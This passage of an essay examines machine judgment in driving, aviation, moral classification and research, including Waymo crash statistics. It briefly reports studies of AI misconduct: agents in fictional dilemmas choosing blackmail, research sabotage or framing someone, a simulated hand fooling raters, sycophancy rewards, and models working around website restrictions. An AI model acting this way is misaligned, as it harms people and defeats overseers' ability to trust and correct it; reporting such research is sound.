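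An engineer can fix this by splitting the rule about delay, so that delays of more than 90 seconds rank above the rule about the line and shorter ones rank below it. The car would then wait a while before passing. But the order of the rules doesn't show why the engineer chose 90 seconds.

Censi and colleagues also let engineers leave two rules unranked. If nobody has decided whether the line or the delay matters more, the rulebook does not rank waiting against passing, and the engineers have to add something before the car can choose. They can add a priority for a particular city without changing the existing ones, which is useful because drivers in Boston and Singapore may treat a solid line differently but agree about pedestrians. Unranked rules also make it obvious where a decision is missing, which numerical weights would tend to hide.

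### What a specification can guarantee

A proof can cover more situations than any road test. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports that a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, confirmed that cars following RSS's distance rules do not collide in the model, at any speed or gap it allows. Driving the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would give only a statistical estimate. The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than B, or if the road is too slippery for the rear car to reach b.

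Proofs can also reveal problems that experts miss. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out conditions under which ACAS X's advice would be safe, compared an early version of its table with them, and found states in which the advice did not meet the conditions. Specialists who review a sample of encounters could easily overlook such states, because the table has far too many entries for anyone to read.

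These specifications are evidence against the process claim for the tasks they cover. ACAS X handles encounters without needing to think about them as a pilot would. A rule can sometimes handle even a case that nobody foresaw. A car that always drove slowly enough to stop within the road it could see would be safe in the case of the injured cyclist lying beyond the stopped lorry, provided that it recognised her once she came into view. This is so even though the case seemed to call for a driver who would wonder why the lorry had stopped. Whoever wrote the rule would have needed to imagine only that something might be hidden there.

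People still choose the braking limits, the penalty assigned to an alert, the order of the rules and the moment at which a driver should have been surprised. They make these choices in advance for every vehicle, which fits the human-decider claim only if that claim is about setting standards rather than approving each manoeuvre. Writing the choices down helps explain disagreements, even when the choices themselves are debatable. Two manufacturers that use braking values of 4 and 6 m/s² can see that their safe distances differ by 20 metres and trace the difference to those values, whereas two drivers who disagree about a safe distance have no such figures to compare.

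ACAS X had an easier task than any self-driving car, because aircraft send each other their altitude by radio and a few numbers describe most of what matters. Cars don't get such simple, complete information about the road. The formula for following distance works only if the car has detected a vehicle ahead, and the rulebook helps only if the car has recognised the shape on the tarmac as a person. Nobody has written satisfactory rules for telling a cyclist from a bin bag in the rain, so engineers train machines to do it from examples.

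## Learning judgment from human examples

Engineers teach a machine to tell a cyclist from a bin bag by collecting pictures, having people label them, and adjusting the numbers in a neural network until its answers match the labels. They can teach decisions in much the same way, either by recording what people do and training the network to copy it, or by having people compare possible actions and training the network to choose the kind they prefer. Nobody has to state a rule, so it matters less that judgment may be impossible to write down as rules. But it is hard to tell whether the network has learned its teachers' judgment or something that only resembles it.

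### Copying what people do

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer a van by copying a human driver. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so his recordings contained almost no examples of how to steer back from the edge. If the van drifted slightly, the camera view no longer matched the recordings, and the network was likely to steer worse and take the van further off course. Pomerleau dealt with this by digitally shifting the camera images sideways and working out how a driver would steer back from each position.

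Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated in 2010 how fast such errors can build up. Let ε be the chance that the copy makes a mistake at any one step, as long as it stays in situations like the recorded ones, and let T be the number of steps. If the copy recovers from each mistake at once, its average number of mistakes is

ε·T

In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong. The average is then close to

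½·ε·T²

provided that ε·T is small. Suppose that ε is 1 in 10,000 and that a car makes ten decisions a second. Over 100 seconds, a car that recovers makes 0.1 mistakes on average, and a car that never recovers makes about 48. Over 200 seconds the figures are 0.2 and about 187. An engineer who tested the two cars only on recordings of human driving would find that both were 99.99% accurate.

A year later Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy. They let the learner drive, asked the expert what to do in each situation the learner had got into, added the answers to the training data and repeated the process. Under suitable conditions, this brings the growth in mistakes back to roughly ε·T. With a real car, it would mean deliberately letting an inexperienced learner get into dangerous situations, so engineers prefer to do it in simulation.

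A network can also copy the right action for the wrong reason. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a network whose input images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings the light coincides with braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and ignores pedestrians. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off and it doesn't brake. A network whose images leave out the dashboard drives better, despite having less information. This is a practical version of Kripke's puzzle about addition, since braking for pedestrians and braking for the light both fit the recorded examples.

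### Learned cars and rare situations

In 2018 Waymo's researchers described ChauffeurNet, a network they trained on 30 million examples of human driving, about 60 days' worth. When they trained it only to imitate, it got stuck behind a parked vehicle in simulation, much as the CyCab would have, although nobody had given it a rule against passing. It learned to go around the vehicle after the researchers added altered recordings, in which the car strayed from its path or crashed, and penalised the bad outcomes.

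Later work at Waymo confirmed that imitation is weakest where mistakes matter most. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues trained a driving network on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Imitation worked well in easy situations, which the recordings covered thoroughly. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the network trains in simulation and gets a reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Failures in the hardest situations fell by more than 38%, so the network became safer partly because of a goal that engineers had written down.

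More data also helps, but slowly. In 2025 Waymo reported on networks trained on 500,000 hours of driving. Their predictions kept improving with more computing power, but each improvement took more of it than the last. Even that much driving would include only about five examples of something that happens once in 100,000 hours.

Developers have therefore begun to collect rare situations deliberately. In October 2025 Waymo released 4,021 recorded scenes of kinds that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Each recording shows only one acceptable response, so Waymo also had people score several possible paths, and it grades a system by how close it comes to the paths they liked. In February 2026 the company described a simulator that can generate scenes its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The recordings and the simulator widen the range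 of familiar cases, but they don't show what the car will do about something neither contained. A simulated elephant also may not move like a real one.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't describe or do themselves. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used this ability to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. Developers have since used the same method to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer.

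The method usually works by giving each action a score, r, and adjusting the scores to fit people's choices according to this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a more lopsided one. Suppose that raters compare waiting behind the stopped lorry with passing it, and 60% prefer waiting. The gap that fits is

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

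The gap would be the same whether every rater was unsure and leaned slightly towards waiting, or 60% were certain the car should wait and 40% were certain it should pass. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a question people find hard from one they disagree about. If engineers train the car only to maximize the score, it will wait every time.

Pooling can also produce a set of decisions that no rater would make. Suppose that three raters consider whether a car should cross a solid line to pass three different obstacles:

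| | Stopped lorry | Slow cyclist | Fallen branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Cross | Cross | Wait |
| Rater B | Cross | Wait | Cross |
| Rater C | Wait | Cross | Cross |
| Pooled scores | Cross | Cross | Cross |

In each case two of the three raters prefer crossing, which gives a gap of ln 2, or 0.693. The trained car crosses every time, although every rater thinks it should sometimes wait. Averaging made the psychologists' judgments in Goldberg's study more accurate because each patient had a correct diagnosis and the random errors cancelled out. If people disagree because they value different things, there may be no correct answer for the average to approach.

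Matching a group's average judgment can mean little when its members barely agree. *TasteBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which food products people will like. Agreement among its 627 tasters was only 0.077, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model still put pairs of products in the panel's average order 66.1% of the time, slightly more often than the median taster, at 65.0%.

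Pooling people's judgments may distort what a machine learns from them as well as blur it. The research company Prolific found that people who chose between AI answers cared about substance more than surface, by about 2.5 to 1. But pooling all their choices made the reward for sycophancy (flattery and easy agreement) look more than twice as large as it was.

Raters can also judge only what they see. In another early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead. The raters approved because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball.

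### Three ways to match a person

People often say that a learned machine only approximates judgment. How serious that is depends on how far the match with a competent person goes:

- **Same outputs on familiar cases.** The car passes stopped lorries when a good driver would, on roads and in traffic like those it learned from.
- **Same outputs under distribution shift.** It also does what a good driver would do when the cases change, for instance when an injured cyclist is lying beyond the lorry.
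- **Same reasons.** It holds back because someone may be hurt, and not because lorries with their hazard lights on happened to go with braking in its training data.

If a car matches human judgment in familiar cases but not when conditions differ from its training data, it only approximates that judgment, and the gap is a safety concern for its passengers. If it also matches human judgment in the new conditions but for different reasons, the only remaining objection is to how it reaches its decisions.

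### Moral judgments

Delphi is probably the best-known attempt to teach a machine moral judgment from examples. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, most of which crowdworkers had made for earlier datasets. A user typed in a situation, and Delphi replied with a short verdict such as "it's rude". People who checked its answers accepted up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger model without this training.

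Delphi could combine considerations in ways that a simple list of forbidden acts could not. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save your child was okay, and that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child was wrong. But when Jiang and colleagues put it online, people soon found phrases that misled it. An early version replied that you should commit genocide "if it makes everybody happy". Almost no one would be swayed by that phrase, but Delphi might have been because it had learned which phrases usually accompany approval. The 92.1% was measured on situations resembling the training data, so it shows little more than that Delphi matches human judgments in familiar cases.

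It is also unclear what Delphi matched. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to Jiang and colleagues, pointed out that Delphi's judgments weren't all moral ones. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule. The reply also questioned how anyone could tell whether a sample of situations represented those that call for moral judgment. When Kathleen Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires in 2022, its answers tended to reflect the principles of its raters' demographic groups. The 2025 journal version of the Delphi paper describes the system more modestly as predicting the moral judgments of Americans, and reports that it has limited cultural awareness and absorbs common biases.

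Later models match people more closely without any special moral training. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. In 2025 Sarah Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in some of these scenarios to give them a very different meaning. People's ratings changed considerably, while GPT-4's stayed almost the same. GPT-4 seems to have responded more to a scenario's wording than to what happened in it. That model is now old, and newer ones may pass this test, but the result shows why a high correlation on published cases is weak evidence of judgment.

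### Teaching the reasons

If examples alone are too ambiguous, a developer can add explanations. Anthropic favors "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The company also wants Claude to have practical wisdom, and hopes it will understand most situations well enough to work out the company's rules for itself.

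Anthropic gives two main reasons for favoring judgment over rigid rules. First, Claude is highly capable, and people let experienced professionals use their judgment instead of making them follow rigid checklists. Second, unexplained rules may teach the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person.

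The constitution keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to attack power grids or water systems. It says firm rules make more sense where errors are severe enough that predictability is critical, or where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough. Most safety-critical work fits those conditions, so the constitution gives reasons to limit judgment there, even though it generally favors judgment over rules.

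Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether reasons teach more than examples do. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of text. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

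| What the training text contained | Amount | Bad choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI making the right choice in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning for the choice | About 30 million | 3% |
| More text of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The examples of good conduct helped little, although they closely resembled the tests. Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests, even though the AI in the advice only talked to somebody and never had to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece to fit the constitution better,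 the rate of bad choices rose to 19%.

These results are evidence that something like judgment can carry over to a new kind of situation, but not that it carries over to every kind. The tests covered three sorts of wrongdoing, all in text, so a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer might still misread a radar display. Kutasov and colleagues also admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

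A related experiment shows that explanations can affect which values a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about the values their developers intended, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents, because the examples fitted both sets of values.

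Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI has noted that a model trained in a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave much more widely. Lindsey, who leads research at Anthropic on how models work internally, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was seven months after Anthropic reported its success with advice.

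The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training text, and most carried over to new situations worse than the best one. They measured the best one on a limited set of tests. By late 2026 models were also doing longer and more varied work, and some of Anthropic's had worked around restrictions on real websites. Explaining reasons seems to be the better method, but a developer can't assume it has worked in situations nobody has tested.

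### The same verdict for different reasons

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru and colleagues (2025) studied both language models' verdicts and how the models reach them. They had six models rate the reliability and political leaning of 2,302 news outlets, and compared the ratings with those of organisations whose staff assess outlets against set criteria. In a further experiment, models and people without special training followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, looking up material from an outlet, rating the outlet and explaining the rating.

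The models' ratings largely agreed with the experts', but their criteria differed from people's. The models seemed to rely on associations between words, such as terms that often appear near the names of unreliable outlets. They also treated outlets on the political left and right differently. Loru and colleagues concluded that the models were approximating judgment by matching patterns, and warned that people may mistake fluent language for knowledge.

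This is good evidence that agreement between people and models doesn't show that they use the same process, but weaker evidence that people judge and models don't. The criteria a model lists may not have produced its rating, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's explanations of their own choices are often wrong too. Expert ratings of well-known outlets have also circulated online for years, so a model may be repeating some of them from its training data. A harder test would use new outlets, or familiar ones that had recently improved or declined.

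People are also easily swayed by things that shouldn't matter. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three newer models rated the logic of the same online comments, some of which were labeled as written by a person or by an AI. The labels biased the people more than the models. This undermines the assumption that the human way of reaching a verdict is sounder, though it doesn't refute Loru and colleagues, who studied a different task and different models.

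Developers of driverless cars have also started training models to give reasons. In October 2025 NVIDIA described Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that writes out the reason for its next action before it chooses a path. Its plans for difficult situations were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that only chose paths. Such a model can evidently give a sensible reason and then do something else, so NVIDIA also had to train it to make its actions fit its explanations, which improved the fit by 37%.

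Written reasons may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can look for the reasons inside the network instead, but nobody can yet identify them reliably.

A machine's reasons may not have to match human reasons at all. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, matching reasons are useful mainly for predicting what the machine will do in untested cases. A car that brakes for people will probably brake for a person in an unusual costume, while one that brakes for a certain outline may not.

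The evidence suggests that on many tasks models match human judgments in familiar cases, sometimes more closely than most individuals do. When cases differ from the training data, the match is only partial. Better training has improved it, but it is hard to predict where it will fail. No study has shown that a model judges for the same reasons people do, and the work on news outlets suggests that some models did not. The claim that machines "only approximate" judgment is therefore reasonable about unfamiliar cases, but mostly unproved if it means that nothing inside them counts as judgment.

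### Choosing experiments

A machine's judgment can also differ from human judgment by being better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can identify which experiments are worth running. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor.

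They measured judgment by how little computing it took to reach a given result. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model got a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, and one by an expert cost about $9,123. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

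Choosing experiments is a good example of what people usually mean by judgment. No rule determines what to try next, and the right choice depends on what has happened so far. The problems were new, so the models could not have looked up the solutions. This result makes it hard to maintain that machines lack judgment in general.

Results on neighbouring tasks are uneven:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, and the researchers' own estimated agreement was 77%.
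- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, the best system picked out both the best and the worst image in a set 26.5% of the time, and human experts did so 68.9% of the time.

Models did best on tests where their answers could be checked against a measurable result. In the other tests, the standard was largely human opinion, so a low score could partly reflect a difference in taste.

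*TasteVal* doesn't settle the question for safety-critical work, because mistakes in its tasks had minor consequences. A useless experiment only used up computing time, which could lower a model's multiplier, and the model could choose which of its submissions counted. A surgeon or a driver can't choose which attempt counts. Two doctors could also have the same average results even if one of them occasionally did something disastrous, and a multiplier averaged over eight problems would not reveal such a difference.

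The tasks also gave accurate feedback, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could have been chance. By contrast, a car that passes a lorry a little too close usually gets no feedback, because nothing happens.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. Mistaking luck for improvement wastes some computing time in research, but the same mistake is more serious at a reactor, where someone might decide after three quiet nights that a faulty alarm is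 safe to ignore.

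## Safety records of systems in use

The main difficulty in reading a safety record is telling a real improvement from luck, because a dangerous system can go a long time without hurting anyone. The most detailed public record of driverless cars is Waymo's. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in and around five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Waymo's crash rates

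In September 2026 Waymo published a comparison of those miles with what human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas. The rates are crashes per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 fewer (95%) |
| An airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 fewer (82%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 fewer (82%) |

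The figure for serious crashes depends on very few events. Waymo's cars had 3, and human drivers would have had about 58. If crashes happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true average behind a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8. Waymo's true reduction in serious crashes could therefore be as high as 99% or as low as 85%, which would still be a very large improvement.

Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

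The advantage also varies a lot with the type of crash. These are the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts and the ones that happened:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
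| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. They include crashes in which a Waymo hit another car and crashes in which another car hit a Waymo. Airbag data suggest that the second kind is more common. When a crash set off an airbag in any vehicle, the Waymo's own airbags fired only about a sixth of the time, compared with about two-thirds for human drivers. When one car hits another from behind, the airbags often fire only in the car behind.

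The driver behind is usually legally at fault in such a crash. But a car that brakes unexpectedly will get hit more often, and driving well includes being predictable to other people. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so the 88 include any that its cars helped cause in this way.

### How the benchmark works

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark as follows:

1. They take police records of crashes, and official estimates of miles driven, for the counties where Waymo operates.
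2. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo's cars use, which leaves out freeways.
3. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.
4. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

The last step corrects for crashes missing from police records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers divide the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo has to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury, so the comparison would be biased against Waymo without the correction. If the correction is removed, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's cars still have 74% fewer injury crashes.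 The other two rows of the first table are uncorrected, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Crash rates also have to be in the same units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash per 100 miles. A company's records cover the crashes its own cars were in, so its crash rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make a driverless fleet look up to twice as dangerous as it is.

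Waymo's researchers had already used this method in a peer-reviewed paper. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and no type of crash in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than people. The reduction at junctions was still 96% after nearly five times as many miles, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

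### A check by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own analysis of federal data on crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, along with incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash took place. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved several companies, to the police. One incident previously counted as a crash was a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

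Of the remaining crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The cars had 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own 82%, although IIHS used a different method.

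IIHS found larger differences between cities than Waymo's figures suggest. It found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results could both be right, because they cover different years and IIHS included crashes that hurt nobody. If they are, Waymo's cars avoid most injury crashes there but still have a fair number of minor ones.

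IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because the regulator requires companies to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Cruise's cars had 50 crashes serious enough to count, which could be a good or terrible record depending on how far they drove. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that the driverless cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the data were not good enough to monitor a much larger fleet.

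### Company data, easy roads and average drivers

Misreporting is unlikely to explain Waymo's low injury rate, though critics object that the mileage figures come from the company itself, which has an interest in the result. For its injury rate to equal the human one, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold. Hiding crashes would be almost as hard, because federal rules require the company to report every crash with an alleged injury, and injured people tend to call the police or a lawyer. The critics' objection is still a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

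*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo's cars now drive in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which makes the injury figures look better. But airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's advantage in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty cars can't explain much of its advantage in injuries.

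The choice of roads is a more serious limit. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to compare, and covers only five areas, whose cities get hardly any snow. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 cities, and the cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A rate from Phoenix may not hold in a city with icy hills.

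Crash counts also omit bad driving that doesn't end in a crash. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June 2026 after some drove past closed ramps into construction sites. San Francisco has complained that robotaxis cause traffic jams. And if a Waymo stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves that crash out unless the Waymo was also hit. The same is true of human drivers, because police records leave out vehicles that touched nothing, but the omission matters more for a car that tends to stop when its software's confidence is low.

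The benchmark is also the average driver, not the careful and competent driver that Britain and the UN want automated cars to match. Nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive carefully. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo came closer to that standard by comparing insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with claims from people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

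That removes most of the advantage of a newer car, but not the advantage of a sober driver. To match Waymo's record, careful drivers would have to be in less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. That seems hard to achieve, because careless drivers still hit careful ones. Waymo's cars probably meet the stricter standard on the streets they use, but this is an inference rather than a measurement.

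### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles, n, that a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human death rate per mile, F, has a convenient short form:

n ≈ 3 / F.

The 3 is there because a fleet that expects three deaths has about a 5% chance of having none. NHTSA (2026) puts the American rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

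3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles is almost exactly that, so a small change in the human rate could put it above or below the threshold. NHTSA estimates the human rate at 0.99 for the first three months of 2026, which would require 303 million miles. The National Safety Council, a charity that counts deaths differently, puts the rate at 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which would require 268 million.

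However, the calculation assumes no deaths, and there has been at least one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other cars died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the death counts because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong. With one death, the calculation requires about 431 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately and reports them only together with serious injuries.

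A fleet could also be much safer than people and still fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human one, it would expect 1.5 deaths over 273 million miles and have only about a 22% chance of passing by having none. The test is good at catching fleets that are no safer than people, but failing it is weak evidence that a fleet is one of them.

Even a pass would leave a lot unknown. The national rate isn't quite the right comparison, because it includes country roads and freeways and Waymo's miles do not. Engineers can reasonably pool miles from successive versions of the software if each is at least as good as the last, but the crash record can't show that it is. The arithmetic also treats crashes as independent events, but a faulty update, unlike one person's bad driving, can affect thousands of cars on the same day.

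People disagree about what to do while the effect of driverless cars on deaths remains uncertain. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets out two arguments that compare the cars to a drug trial. A neurosurgeon points out that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. A critic of the industry replies that regulators would have halted a drug trial with this many deaths. The neurosurgeon's argument is stronger, because a trial should be judged by whether more people die with the drug than without it. But unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians haven't agreed to take part.

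### What people still supply

Waymo's cars drive without a person on board, but remote assistants help when the software can't determine how to proceed. The car sends a question to an assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around an obstacle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that assistants don't drive the cars and that the software can reject their suggestions. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

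The office of the American senator Edward Markey reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that it asked seven companies how often their assistants help, and that all seven refused to answer. Waymo's other figures set an upper limit. Its cars were driving more than four million miles a week, so if all 70 assistants had been busy every second, they could have given each mile about 11 seconds of attention on average. The real figure is probably far lower, since some assistants have to be free for the next question. The cars therefore do nearly all the driving, but the assistants help in the situations that are hardest for the software.

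A remote assistant's advice can also make things worse. Markey's office cites a case in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information, although the companies had all said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and don't need an American driving licence, which the office considers a serious risk. Waymo could measure whether these assistants make more mistakes and publish the results.

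Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues for assessing the safety of the car and its remote assistants together. The crash rates reflect this combined safety because they include every mile on which an assistant helped. That is enough for a passenger, who needs the whole arrangement to be safe, but it makes the rates harder to use as evidence of what the software could do alone.

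People also decide where and when the cars operate. Waymo's staff map a city's streets in detail before the service opens, so the software already has the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Managers choose which districts to serve, when to add freeways, and whether to suspend the service in a storm, much as a driver might decide not to drive home in fog. They also decide whether each new version of the software is safe enough to release. People at Waymo still make most of these decisions, and a low crash rate is partly a sign that they have made them well.

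### A fighter that takes over from its pilot

Waymo's cars request human help, whereas the F-16 fighter has an automatic system that takes control when the pilot fails. The US Air Force has fitted these jets with the automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014 because many pilots had died by flying working aircraft into the ground. Some had lost track of which way was up, and others had passed out in hard turns.

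The system continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to get in the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid collisions. Pilots would have switched off a system that interrupted low flying, so this one waits until slightly after an alert pilot would have pulled up. Pilots can also override it.

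In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his jet dived towards the desert faster than sound. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive as he was regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

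Unlike Waymo's record, this one contains few events and no rate. But it is fairly clear what would have happened in each case without the system, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive. A few such cases can therefore be more convincing than several years without a crash.

The system is also evidence against the view that a person must always have the last word. The student would have died if each recovery had required the pilot's approval. The Air Force could give the machine this authority because the decision is narrow. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, so the system doesn't have to weigh one aim against another. A system that could break off an attack because it predicted too many civilian deaths would have to weigh competing aims, and a good record of preventing crashes would be no evidence that it could.

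### Diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything. In 2018 American regulators authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a medical diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

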